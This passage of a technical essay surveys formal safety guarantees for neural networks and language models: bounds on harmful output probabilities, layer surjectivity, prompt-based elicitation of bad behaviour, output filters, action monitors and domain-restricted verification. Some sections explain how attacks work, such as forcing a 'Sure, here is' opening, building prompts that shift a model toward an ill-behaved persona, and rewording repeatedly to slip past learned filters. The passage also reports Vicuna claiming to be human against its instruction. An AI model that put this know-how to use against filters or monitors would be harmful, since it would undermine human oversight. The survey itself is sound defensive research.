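where zᵢ is the token's score and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token always has some chance of coming next, and every sequence of tokens has some chance of appearing. If GPT-2's scores never lay more than 30 apart, each token would have a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and any given 100-token text would have a probability of at least 10^−1,773.

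This failure does not indicate danger, because it applies equally to harmful and harmless texts, and the probabilities can be far too small to matter.

Deployed software often discards unlikely tokens before sampling, or always takes the token with the highest score. Most texts then have probability zero for any given prompt. But with some other prompt, the tokens of s might still score high enough to be chosen, and we can't determine whether such a prompt exists just from the fact that softmax probabilities are always positive.

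### Limiting the probability of a text

A more realistic property tolerates a small probability t:

for every prompt x: P(s | x) ≤ t.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, call such a bound an atomic certificate. They consider a system that answers ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. For this system, t would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which they round to 10⁻⁹. That limit is enough if only one text is forbidden. With a thousand forbidden texts, each would need a limit a thousand times lower to keep the total the same, and a harmful set of instructions can be worded in far more than a thousand ways.

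For a bare model, the property also conflicts with usefulness. Someone can paste s into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. If the model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, it will reproduce a 100-token text about 90% of the time, so the property fails for any t below 0.9. A model that could not copy would be bad at quoting documents, correcting drafts and editing code. Emde and colleagues know of no certificate for a general-purpose model except the trivial one with t = 1.

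The same problem arises in copyright. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) calls it unrealistic to require that a model never reproduce a copyrighted work, because users can tell typical models to print a text that they supply. Cohen also considers the requirement unnecessary, since in that case the copying is clearly the user's fault. Likewise, a user who pastes in the nerve agent instructions already has them, so the model's copy provides no new help.

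### Limiting help that the user lacked

A guarantee closer to what developers want would be that, for every prompt, the model has a probability below t of giving harmful help the user did not already have. This requires a baseline for what the user could have done without the model.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure harm by how much a user learns. Let p₀ be the probability that the user assigns to the correct answer to a dangerous question before consulting the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. They define the leakage as

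p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

If a user asks the model to repeat instructions they already know, p₁ = p₀ and the leakage is zero. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives only 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but after the second the user still has little idea of the answer.

Cohen's baseline for copyright is an imagined "clean room", in which the developer trained the model without a given work or anything derived from it. If a user would copy the work in the clean room with probability at most β, then the probability of copying with the real model must be at most κ. A similar baseline for dangerous knowledge would be what the user could achieve with a model trained without the dangerous material. This baseline would be harder to define, because a capable model might derive some of that material from ordinary science.

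A guarantee of this kind also has to cover series of prompts. An earlier copyright definition, near access-freeness, compares the real model p with a model safe_c that never had access to the work c. It requires

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_c(y | x)

for every prompt x, every output y and every protected work c. This is a guarantee over every prompt, yet Cohen proved that a model can satisfy it and still let users recover training text word for word. In one construction, a fixed series of prompts extracts k bits of the training data per answer. At 10 bits per answer, 1,000 prompts would recover a 10,000-bit text, although each answer stays within the limit. Glukhov and colleagues therefore limit the expected leakage over a whole series of queries.

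They also prove that such a limit on what malicious users learn restricts what other users learn, because many facts serve both harmful and harmless purposes.

The largest obstacle is defining harmful help. A verifier would need a formal rule for judging whether an output is harmful, perhaps given a description of the user. The leakage formula does not supply this rule, since someone must first list the dangerous questions and their correct answers. The set of harmful answers, like the set of meaningful images, depends on human judgement.

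### Can some input produce any output?

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask whether training could make it impossible for a model to produce some outputs. They prove that when the inputs can be any lists of numbers, the main building block of modern language models is surjective, meaning that every possible output has an input that produces it.

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, here a vector of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds a correction to its input:

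g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Here f is the layer's main computation. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length and then multiplies and shifts its entries by learned constants. This arrangement is called pre-layer normalisation because LN comes before f. The theorem is that if f is continuous, then for every target vector y there is an input x with g(x) = y.

The proof relies on the correction, h(x) = f(LN(x)), being bounded. The outputs of LN all lie within a fixed distance of the origin, and a continuous function is bounded on such a region, so there is a number M with ‖h(x)‖ ≤ M for every x. In the simplest case, x is a single number. As x increases, x + h(x) goes from far below any target to far above it, so by continuity it must equal the target at some x.

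With more dimensions, the argument needs a fixed point:

1. Reaching y means finding an x with x + h(x) = y, or equivalently x = y − h(x).
2. Define F(x) = y − h(x). Its length is never more than ‖y‖ + M, so F sends the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself.
3. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Call this point x*.
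4. Then x* = y − h(x*), so g(x*) = y.

Real implementations add a small constant inside LN, which keeps it continuous even when all the entries of a vector are equal.

The same proof works for sequences of vectors, so it covers attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective. Since the proof holds for any weights, safety training cannot remove the property while the architecture stays the same.

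This is stronger than the fact that softmax gives every token a positive probability. The model scores each token by how well the final vector matches that token's embedding. If a token's embedding matches itself better than it matches any other token's embedding, some input makes that token the model's first choice. Discarding unlikely tokens would then not protect against someone who could choose the input vectors.

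Jiang and Haghtalab tested the result on GPT-2. Their targets were 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2's training, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. For each target, they started with input vectors of zeros and adjusted them one position at a time, using 200 small steps that reduced the error. They found inputs that produced all 45 targets, taking about ten seconds per token. They conclude that a model's ability to output a sentence is not by itself evidence that the sentence was in its training data, particularly when the input is unusual.

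### Limits of the surjectivity result

The experimenters set the input vectors directly instead of typing prompts, using one vector for each output token. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per vector, and the experimenters could adjust all of them to select one token out of 50,257, so the input could encode the entire sentence. Someone typing a prompt can choose only among the 50,257 embeddings in the model's table, and the theorem does not guarantee that any combination of those will produce that sentence.

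The experiment also left out the usual step of feeding each output back in as the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove in an appendix that surjectivity fails when this step is included. Suppose the model's first output vector is b₁, and b₁ then becomes the next input. Each layer passes its input along and adds a correction of limited size, so the next output b₂ can differ from b₁ by at most some constant C:

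‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C.

No input can produce a pair of vectors further apart than C, whatever its length.

They call this limitation "arguably reassuring", but it does not rule out any particular text. The highest-scoring token depends on the final vector's direction, not its length. Two short vectors can be close together and still point in different directions, so a pair within the limit could produce any two tokens that the model is able to choose. In the proof, the model also receives the raw vector back as input, whereas a deployed model converts the vector into a token and looks up that token's embedding.

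A counting argument shows more directly that typed prompts cannot produce every text. If the software always picks the most likely next token, each prompt produces only one text. There are fewer prompts of at most 1,000 tokens than texts of 2,000 tokens, so some of those texts have no such prompt that produces them. But nearly all texts of that length are gibberish, and the argument gives no reason to think that the harmful ones are among the texts without a prompt.

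Even when a suitable input exists, an attacker may be unable to find it. The theorem doesn't limit how much computation the search might take, and an attacker searching for an input that produces an exact output must already know that output. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that an attacker therefore can't use surjectivity directly to learn secrets. But they point out that many attacks aim only for a known opening, such as "Sure, here is", after which the model may generate the dangerous content itself.

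Surjectivity is therefore a poor measure of danger. A program that returns whatever the user types is surjective and harmless. Conversely, a model that is not surjective because it cannot produce certain kinds of gibberish could still produce every harmful text.

The theorem applies more directly to systems whose inputs are continuous. Jiang and Haghtalab extend it to image generators that start from random noise and turn it into a picture through fixed steps. For almost any setting of the weights, every picture has some starting noise that produces it. An ordinary user usually cannot choose this noise, but someone who runs the generator on their own computer can.

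### Bringing out a bad behaviour with ordinary text

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) study kinds of behaviour, such as rudeness or dishonesty, and prompts made of sentences. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, assumes that every sentence has a true score B, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They measure the model's behaviour after a prompt as the average score of the next sentence it writes.

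The framework treats the model's distribution over text, ℙ, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

ℙ = α ℙ₋ + (1 − α) ℙ₊.

The number α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt, and good safety training makes it very small. The main theorem needs two further assumptions:

- After any prompt at all, the average score of the ill-behaved part is at most γ, a negative number.
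- In text drawn from the ill-behaved part, each new sentence is more likely under ℙ₋ than under ℙ₊, by more than β on average when measured as the logarithm of the ratio. This remains true however long the text becomes.

Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

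The prompt works by changing the weights of the two parts. After a prompt x, the odds that the model is continuing as the ill-behaved part are

(α / (1 − α)) · (ℙ₋(x) / ℙ₊(x)).

If α is one in a billion and β is 5, each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part multiplies the odds in favor of that part by about e⁵, or 148. The odds are about 1 to 2 after four such sentences and about 72 to 1 after five.

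Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making bad behaviour rarer gives limited protection. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences when α is one in a billion and about nine when it is one in a billion billion. Generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds log(1,000)/β, or 1.4 sentences.

A fixed instruction that the developer places before every prompt helps more, because the attack must grow roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Based on ratios that Wolf and colleagues measured for one behaviour, ten sentences of instructions would add about 20 sentences to an attack that works with 90% probability. In a conversation, the attacker must also write enough to outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies.

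Wolf and colleagues tested the framework on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They could not isolate a real ill-behaved part, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable as a stand-in. When they prompted the original model with text the copy had written, its behaviour deteriorated after a few sentences, close to the three that their fitted values predicted. A standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. For the same behaviour, β was about a fifth as large in the version of the model without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

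The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and makes each sentence rude with probability 1/100, independently of the others. No prompt can make rudeness more common in this model. The theorem does not apply because the model has no component with a fixed starting weight that stays rude sentence after sentence. So a small probability of bad behaviour is not enough for the theorem to apply, and the model must also contain something like a persistent character that the prompt can bring out.

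Language models adapt to the character of the text they are given, so the assumption is plausible for many of them. But the experiments cover only one family of models from 2023. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, so an attack would count as a success even if the model wrote one rude sentence and then apologised. For long instructions, where the harm depends on the whole text, the scores and constants would have to be redefined.

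Because these attacks are fluent text, a guarantee restricted to meaningful prompts would still have to cover them, though it would exclude the artificial vectors in the GPT-2 experiment.

### What remains possible for the model alone

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so under plain sampling from a model with no added filters, no text can be guaranteed impossible. If the model can reliably copy a text when prompted, there is also no useful limit on that text's probability across all prompts. Neither conclusion needs the surjectivity theorem, which mainly shows that training alone cannot shrink the set of vectors the layers can produce.

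It is still possible in principle to guarantee that a model will never give users harmful help they did not already have. Surjectivity does not rule this out, because an attacker who must already know the output gains nothing by getting the model to produce it. Behavior Expectation Bounds rule it out only for models with a persistent ill-behaved part that can supply such help. Wolf and colleagues limit their conclusion to training that reduces a behaviour without removing it. No prompt can extract dangerous knowledge from a model that lacks it and cannot work it out, although nobody knows how to prove that a large model meets this condition.

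Proving anything about all prompts by direct calculation is also far beyond current tools. Even BEAVER, a verifier made for language models, bounds the probability of a forbidden output for one prompt at a time.

### What a filter changes

The theorems about layers and mixtures concern the model alone. A filter that replaces some outputs with a refusal can make the combined system satisfy a rule that the model breaks. The simplest example is a program that blocks any reply containing the exact text s. No prompt can then make the system output s, and proving this requires no analysis of the neural network. But a translation or paraphrase of s would still get through.

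Emde and colleagues use a more flexible filter, called VALID, to keep a model on one subject. Besides the main model L, it uses a small guide model G, trained only on text about that subject. The main model proposes a reply y of N tokens, and the system returns it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k sets how strict the filter is. Otherwise the system tries again, up to T times, and then abstains. A reply that passes has a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y) on each attempt, so its total probability is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). A reply that fails the test never reaches the user. The limit does not depend on x, because the guide never sees the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including gibberish.

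The filter achieves this by preventing the system from copying some text on request. If a user asks a medical chatbot to repeat a passage about tax fraud, L gives the passage a high probability but G gives it a tiny one, so the system rejects it.

Emde and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B and a guide trained on medical questions. When they set the filter so that no off-topic answer in their test set could have a probability above 10⁻⁵ on any prompt, it wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic answers, and the system's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. At a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%. The limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹ for one forbidden response a year lies between these two settings.

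The proof covers every prompt, but the forbidden answers are only a sample of the off-topic texts a model could write. The guide also makes mistakes because it does not take the prompt into account. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about filing taxes and a terrible one to a question about taking showers, but a guide trained on tax advice would treat both alike. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide can keep a medical chatbot on the topic of medicine, but that does not make the chatbot's advice safe.

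*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares several models so that it doesn't have to define harm. Suppose a developer has five models and believes that at least three are safe, without knowing which. The system picks a model at random, draws a reply from it, and calculates the probability that each of the five gives this reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the three lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all five. If it rejects R replies in a row, it abstains.

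For every prompt and every possible set of unsafe outputs, the system's chance of giving an unsafe reply is at most R times the average chance for the three safest models. If three of the five models each have a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe reply and R is 10, the system's chance is at most one in 100,000, even if an attacker controls the other two.

In exchange, the system may refuse to answer. Let Z be the sum, over all possible replies, of the average of the three lowest probabilities the models give each reply. The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. For R = 10, this is about 3% when Z is 0.3 but 90% when Z is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, since they can word the same answer in many ways.

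This method protects better against backdoors than against ordinary attacks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three of the five models, whereas some prompts that defeat safety training already work on many models. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so information can still leak over repeated use.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a general limit on filters. The paper calls a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rule forbids it. This is because an exact filter would itself be such an algorithm. The table applies this result to several rules.

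| Rule | Is exact enforcement possible? |
|---|---|
| Block texts that contain a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| Block all false statements of arithmetic and pass all true ones | No |
| Block all programs that would perform a harmful action if run | No |
| Block any fixed set of texts, when outputs have a maximum length | Yes in principle, but no general method can build the filter |
| Stop a running program just before a harmful action | Yes, if the monitor sees every action and can stop it |

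Filters may still work well in practice despite the negative results. A filter can block every forbidden output if it also blocks some permitted ones, and the theorem allows such mistakes to be very rare on average. The theorem also does not cover human readers, because its result about harmful messages assumes a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

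Filters that inspect only the prompt have an additional limit. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that Ball and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient prompt filter exists for certain models. A filter that checks the output doesn't have to predict what the model will do with a strange prompt, but it still has to judge whether the output is harmful.

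Amer and colleagues favour controlling an AI agent's actions over judging the text that requests them. A monitor that blocks every attempt to delete a protected file does so whether the prompt is readable, gibberish or contains a hidden trigger. This guarantee holds exactly for every possible prompt, as long as the monitor can detect every way the agent could delete the file.

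## Guarantees limited to a defined set of inputs

A domain-relative guarantee keeps the words "for every input" but applies them only to a chosen set S:

∀x ∈ S: Q(x, f(x)).

If the input set S contains photographs and no static, a verifier that searches S can't return static as a counterexample. But someone must describe S precisely enough for a verifier to search it, and the guarantee applies to a deployed system only while its inputs stay inside S.

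### Small regions around the training data

The easiest set to define contains every image within ε of at least one training image. Proving a property on this set takes one local check per training image. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call this the most common approach. They argue that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will encounter in operation, but researchers usually cannot define those inputs mathematically, so they settle for small regions around known examples.

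Cordeiro and colleagues find this inadequate because datasets are too large to write into a specification. A training set can hold hundreds of millions of items, and the robustness property for a single image takes a couple of thousand lines in the standard language for verifiers. Newer languages let a specification refer to a dataset stored elsewhere, but the verifier must still run every check. *VeriFlow*, by Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, reports that about 170 local checks of a very small digit classifier took 3.7 seconds in total. At that rate, checking 100 million images would take 25 days, and a larger network would need far longer for each image.

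Even a complete set of proofs would not cover most new photographs. If a car photographs a stop sign from a metre further back than in any training image, many pixels change by much more than the few brightness levels that ε usually allows, so the new photograph lies outside every region the proofs cover.

Cordeiro and colleagues also see no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that never occur in normal operation. That is reasonable only if no attacker can choose the inputs.

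### Images that a generator can draw

A generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. S can then be the set of all images G(z) for z within stated limits. The verifier treats G followed by the classifier f as one network and searches over z, so every counterexample is an image the generator can produce.

The naive definition of global robustness still fails when S is restricted in this way, because a continuous generator that produces both 3s and 7s can also produce a series of images that changes from a 3 to a 7 in small steps. Researchers avoid this problem by training a separate generator for each class, or by checking that answers are correct rather than that they stay the same.

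Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use a separate generator G_c for each digit c. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, for every digit c,

Pr(for every z′ with ‖z − z′‖∞ ≤ ε: f(G_c(z′)) = c) ≥ 1 − δ,

where z is random noise. The classifier must label every small variation of a generated image correctly, but the definition tolerates failures for a share δ of the noise. This tolerance is needed because generators make mistakes. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, 96 were recognisable as the intended digit. A rule covering every generated image would have forced the classifier to name a digit in the other four as well.

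Checking the definition to within about one percentage point would take about 10,000 local checks, each lasting from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, so Fijalkow and Gupta looked for failures instead and found some in less than a minute. Their eight classifiers were all more than 99% accurate on the standard test images, but between 92.8% and 97.7% accurate on images from generators trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Some of this drop may come from the generators' mistakes.

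The choice of training images mattered little. Two generators trained on separate halves of a larger dataset gave nearly the same results. But they had the same design and source of data, so both could fail to produce the same styles of handwriting.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, chose latent numbers with a physical meaning. They trained a generator on 10,000 images from a driving simulator to draw the view from a car, given its distance d from a lane marker and its angle θ to the marker. The images had only 16 by 16 pixels. A second network estimated the distance from the image, and a verifier checked that

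|f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

for every distance and angle in a region. They divided the region into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.01 radians. In 208 hours, the verifier proved the property on 55% of the cells and found counterexamples in 14%. It reached no answer on the rest.

These counterexamples are easier to use than noisy images. Each is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can place the simulated car there and take a new picture. Many failures occurred close to the marker at negative angles or about three metres away at positive ones, so the engineer knows where to collect more training data.

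However, this generator draws exactly one picture for each distance and angle. Its images therefore form a two-dimensional sheet in a 256-dimensional space, and a camera image with a little grain or an unexpected shadow lies off the sheet. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the generated images averaged 0.823 against the simulator images they were meant to reproduce. Strictly speaking, the proofs cover almost no real images. Covering real images would require a proof for every image within some distance of the sheet, and evidence that real images fall within that distance.

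### VeriFlow: searching only the likely images

VeriFlow avoids the thin sheet by using a flow model, a generator that software can also run backwards. Its latent vector has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so every possible image corresponds to exactly one latent vector. The method of Abu Zaid and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train a flow model F on images of one class, so that latent vectors drawn from a simple distribution become images like the training data.
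2. Build F mainly from layers that split their input into two parts, (a, b), and return (a, b + m(a)), where m is an ordinary ReLU network. Subtracting m(a) reverses the step. Such a layer never stretches or squeezes volume, and the remaining layers stretch it by the same factor everywhere.
3. The probability density of an image x is then a constant times the density of its latent vector F⁻¹(x). One image is therefore denser than another exactly when its latent vector is.
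4. Choose a latent distribution whose density depends only on the sum |z₁| + … + |z_d| and falls as the sum grows. The densest region with total probability q is then the set of vectors whose sum is at most some radius r.
5. Adjust r on images held back from training, so that a share q of them falls inside the region.
6. Give the verifier F followed by the classifier, and let it search only vectors whose sum is at most r. The limit on the sum and the networks are all piecewise linear, so existing verifiers can handle them.

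A longer version of the paper, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), compares these counterexamples with those from an unrestricted search. In separate tests, the verifier checked whether a digit classifier was confident whenever it answered "7" or "8". The classifier used images of 10 by 10 pixels and was about 90% accurate. The verifier returned noise when it could search all grey images, but when it was limited to the densest 1% according to the flow model, it returned images that looked like a 7 and an 8 and received low confidence. A developer can learn from those images where the classifier is weak on real digits.

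The paper shows only a few such images, so it illustrates the difference without measuring how often it occurs. The restricted search also leaves out about 99% of digits if the flow model is accurate. A larger region would include more digits but could bring back stranger counterexamples.

To count a classifier as robust, Abu Zaid and colleagues require it to give F(z) and x′ the same label for every latent vector z in the region and every image x′ within ε of F(z). The region is in one piece, so the chain argument applies and every image generated from it must get the same label. The developer wants this here because the flow model has learned only one digit.

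The test used 28-by-28-pixel images of zeros. With ε = 0.001, the proof took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 160 to 170 separate local checks. An ε of 0.001 is less than one brightness level, so it allows no change to an ordinary image file. The proof is still useful because it shows that every image in the region gets the same label.

But Abu Zaid and colleagues confined the verifier to a small box containing less than 1% of the intended region, because it behaved erratically when given several networks. They acknowledge that the running times may therefore be optimistic. In the 2024 version, the exact verifier Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region that ERAN, a faster but less precise verifier, handled in 20 milliseconds. Proving the property over the full region could take much longer, or require a less precise method that more often fails to prove properties that are true.

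Abu Zaid and colleagues also tested whether the flow model had learned the data correctly. The latent vectors of real zeros had almost the right distribution of lengths, but they did not point in all the directions the model assumed. Parts of the region therefore probably produce images unlike any real zero. A proof that covers these extra images is still valid, but an attempted proof can fail because of them, even though they are only noise.

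### Learned models of wear, weather and lighting

A short formula can describe a shift or a change of brightness, but not how snow settles on a road sign. A generator can learn changes like the snow from examples. It takes a scene and a number z that controls the change. The verifier then tries to prove that the tested model's answer stays acceptable for every z in a chosen range.

Serrano and colleagues tried this with worn lane markers. They erased a diagonal strip of varying width from the marker in randomly chosen training images, without giving the generator the width of each gap. The generator learned to control the gap with a single number z. The verifier searched over distance, angle and z together. It verified 37% of the 242 cells, found counterexamples in 36% and was inconclusive on 27%.

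The property in this experiment was very weak. The true distance varied only from 0.75 to 1 metre, but the property allowed errors of up to half a metre. A network that always output 0.875 metres would have passed in every cell. The main results also cover only values of z from −0.1 to 0.1. If z follows a standard normal distribution, as is usual for this kind of generator, that range contains about 8% of its values.

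A limit on z is also hard to interpret. Serrano and colleagues had to restrict part of the network during training to stop z from changing the viewpoint as well as the gap. Even then, someone has to measure the generated images to find out how many centimetres a limit of 0.1 corresponds to. The problem is worse with weather, because a generator trained on light snow may never draw a sign half buried in snow, whatever the value of z.

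### Text and the embedding gap

For text, researchers usually define S as a region of embedding space. Every sentence has an embedding, but most points in the space don't correspond to any sentence, and no procedure lists the sentences that fall in a given region. A proof can therefore cover infinitely many points but no new sentence, or it can cover a sentence that belongs to a different class. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap in *NLP Verification* (2024).

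The problem also occurs outside text. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that can only be "yes" or "no", which engineers encode as 0 or 1. To save time, verifiers often search the whole interval between 0 and 1, so they may report a failure at a meaningless value such as 0.97. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues present a language in which engineers write properties in physical units such as metres, and software translates these into the scaled numbers the network uses. This works when a known formula relates the two, but no formula recovers a sentence from its embedding.

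Casadio and colleagues measured the gap using classifiers for "are you a robot?" questions and medical queries, like those in the competition's text task. They placed a region around every relevant training sentence, then counted the regions a verifier could prove and the automatically generated variants of the sentences that fell inside any region. The variants contained typos, changed words and, for medical queries, rephrasings.

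| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical queries: proved | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each number may change by 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Each number may change by 0.05 | 1.79% | 38.47% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Smallest box around some of its variants | 11.69% | 47.67% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

The first row comes from ERAN and the other two from Marabou, which can prove more. Nearly all of the tiny regions around medical queries (97.86%) were provable, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 variants, so someone who saw only the percentage would badly overestimate what had been proved.

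Boxes built from variants worked better than similarly sized regions built without them. Training the classifiers to resist the worst points in such boxes raised the share proved further, to 45% for robot questions and 82% for medical queries. With a stronger verifier, the medical figure rose to 88%.

A later experiment added rewordings by Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and counted only variants inside boxes the verifier had proved. For the best medical classifier, the verifier proved 73.5% of the boxes, and these contained 70.6% of the variants. For robot questions, the figures were 21.9% and 21.7%. The percentages in each pair are close, probably because the boxes were built from the same variants. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about wordings that nobody generated.

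Casadio and colleagues also checked whether the boxes contained sentences of the wrong class. In the worst case, 3 of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions (0.09%) did. They appear to have counted only boxes that the verifier had proved, which would make the rate about 0.4% among proved boxes. One of the sentences was "You a chump", which the classifier was guaranteed to treat as a question about being a robot. They found no such errors for medical queries. But they tested only variants of sentences in the dataset, and an attacker could search for a sentence that falls in the wrong box.

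The boxes can also be wrong from the start if a rewording changes the meaning. Two people judged a sample of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions. One thought the original label no longer applied to 20% of them and the other thought so for 24%, though they often disagreed about which ones. Some rewordings were just odd, such as "Baldness is upon thee!" for "Hair loss!".

### What the proof inherits from the set

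In all these methods, a proof applies to real inputs only if S contains them. The evidence that it does is empirical, so a faster verifier cannot provide it. If S is too narrow, it leaves out real inputs, but widening it too far can let in noise that again makes the proof fail.

The generator and the model under test may also have been trained on data that lacks the same cases. Serrano and colleagues trained their generator and their distance estimator on the same 10,000 images. If those images contained no puddles, the estimator would never have learned to handle puddles and the generator would never draw one, so the proof could succeed without covering any image with a puddle. Wing warned about this circularity. Training the generator on separately collected data would reduce the risk, though both collections could still omit the same rare event.

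### Turning an operating domain into a real limit

An operating domain describes S in words. Driving standards use the term "operational design domain" and define it by conditions such as weather, time of day, road type and location. European guidance on machine learning in aviation uses the same term. But specifying "daylight and dry roads only" doesn't prevent the system from receiving an image of snow at night. The limit is enforced only if a monitor checks the conditions and hands control to a person or a simpler system when they are not met.

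A car can easily check some conditions, using a clock, a satellite position, a speedometer and a rain sensor to restrict itself to certain roads on dry days. These checks limit the driving conditions but don't limit the pixels its camera records. At noon on a permitted road, the camera can still have a dirty lens, or record low winter sun or a sticker that an attacker has put on a sign.

A monitor that examines the image itself must satisfy a stricter requirement. If X is the whole input domain, then

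∀x ∈ X: monitor accepts x ⇒ x ∈ S.

This is a whole-domain guarantee about the monitor. Restricting the main model's guarantee to S has moved the original problem to the monitor, which must correctly handle every array of pixels, including static. If the monitor is a neural network trained to recognise daylight photographs, it can make confident mistakes on strange inputs, just as the main model can. A second monitor that checks the first would have the same problem.

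### Where the regress stops

The regress stops when the monitor's test defines S. VeriFlow's region would allow this. For any image x, software can run the flow model backwards to get F⁻¹(x), add up the absolute values of its components, and accept x only if the sum is at most r. Every accepted image is then in S. Some accepted images may be visual static, but the proof covers those too.

Which images the monitor accepts still depends on how well the flow model has learned the data. With a poor flow model, the monitor would reject many photographs and accept more noise. The classifier would be stable on that noise, but its answers would be meaningless. In the experiment on zeros, a monitor that accepted only images in the small box would probably reject nearly every real zero. The method also requires a generator that software can reverse exactly. A monitor for Serrano and colleagues' thin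 sheet would reject almost every camera image.

Software can test sentences in the same way, by computing a sentence's embedding and comparing each of its 30 numbers with the limits of each box that has a proved label. If the embedding falls inside a box, the classifier is certain to give the sentence that box's label, though the label may be wrong for the sentence's meaning. A chatbot that refused every sentence outside the boxes would reject nearly all ordinary conversation, so in practice it would have to rely on the classifier without a guarantee for those sentences.

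When the inputs are a few physical quantities, simple range checks are enough to confirm that a guarantee applies. In ACAS Xu, the aircraft system with five inputs, ordinary code can check that each value lies within the range covered by the proof. This assumes that the sensors are accurate, since a wrong reading can also lie within the range.

Sometimes a proof can show that the inputs will never leave S, so no monitor has to reject anything. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a simulated car on a road 6 units wide, so its position must stay between −3 and 3. A sensor measures the position with an error of at most 0.25, so readings on the road lie between −3.25 and 3.25. At each step, a neural network receives the current reading s and the previous reading s′, and returns a change in sideways velocity, c. The wind can shift by at most 1 per step. A verifier proved that whenever both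 readings are within the range,

|c + 2s − s′| < 1.25.

With no change in wind or steering, the car would repeat its last movement and go to 2p − p′, where p is its current position and p′ its previous one. Steering adds c. Using readings in place of the true positions introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind can add 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the centre, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is then in the range too, and the same argument applies to every later step. Given the assumptions about wind and sensor error, the proof therefore shows that the network's inputs stay within the range.

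Text systems can use simple filters if they accept only a narrow format. A program that accepts only "cancel order" followed by eight digits has 100 million possible inputs. At 1,000 inputs a second, a developer could run the model on all of them in 28 hours, without a verifier. For free text, software can limit the length, remove unusual characters, and decode and re-encode the tokens so that only sequences a person could type remain. These checks are exact, but they cannot separate harmless questions from harmful ones.

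### How reliable are learned input filters?

An open chatbot therefore needs a learned filter to judge what a message means. Casadio and colleagues first tested whether Vicuna could do this itself by instructing it to give a fixed reply whenever someone asked about its nature. Vicuna gave that reply to only 58% of these questions, and it claimed to be human at least five times. With a similar instruction for medical queries, it gave the fixed reply to 70%. These figures exclude about 40% of the answers, which were empty because of technical errors. Vicuna is also much weaker than current models.

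A small classifier trained for the task did better, detecting 91% of robot questions. But on test questions with typos and rewordings, it detected only 72%. Training it on the worst points in the boxes raised these figures to 99% and 95%, but the share of its alarms that were false also rose, from 4% to 15%. With a larger embedding model, the trained classifier detected 99.8% of the original questions, but 40% of its alarms were false.

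These tests used random changes, so they are weak evidence of how the filter would perform against someone trying to get past it. If a filter misses 5% of rewordings independently, a person who keeps rewording the same question will get past it after about 20 attempts on average. An automated search could need far fewer by learning from each refusal. More training can lower the miss rate, but the cryptographic limit on prompt filters means no efficient filter can work for every model.

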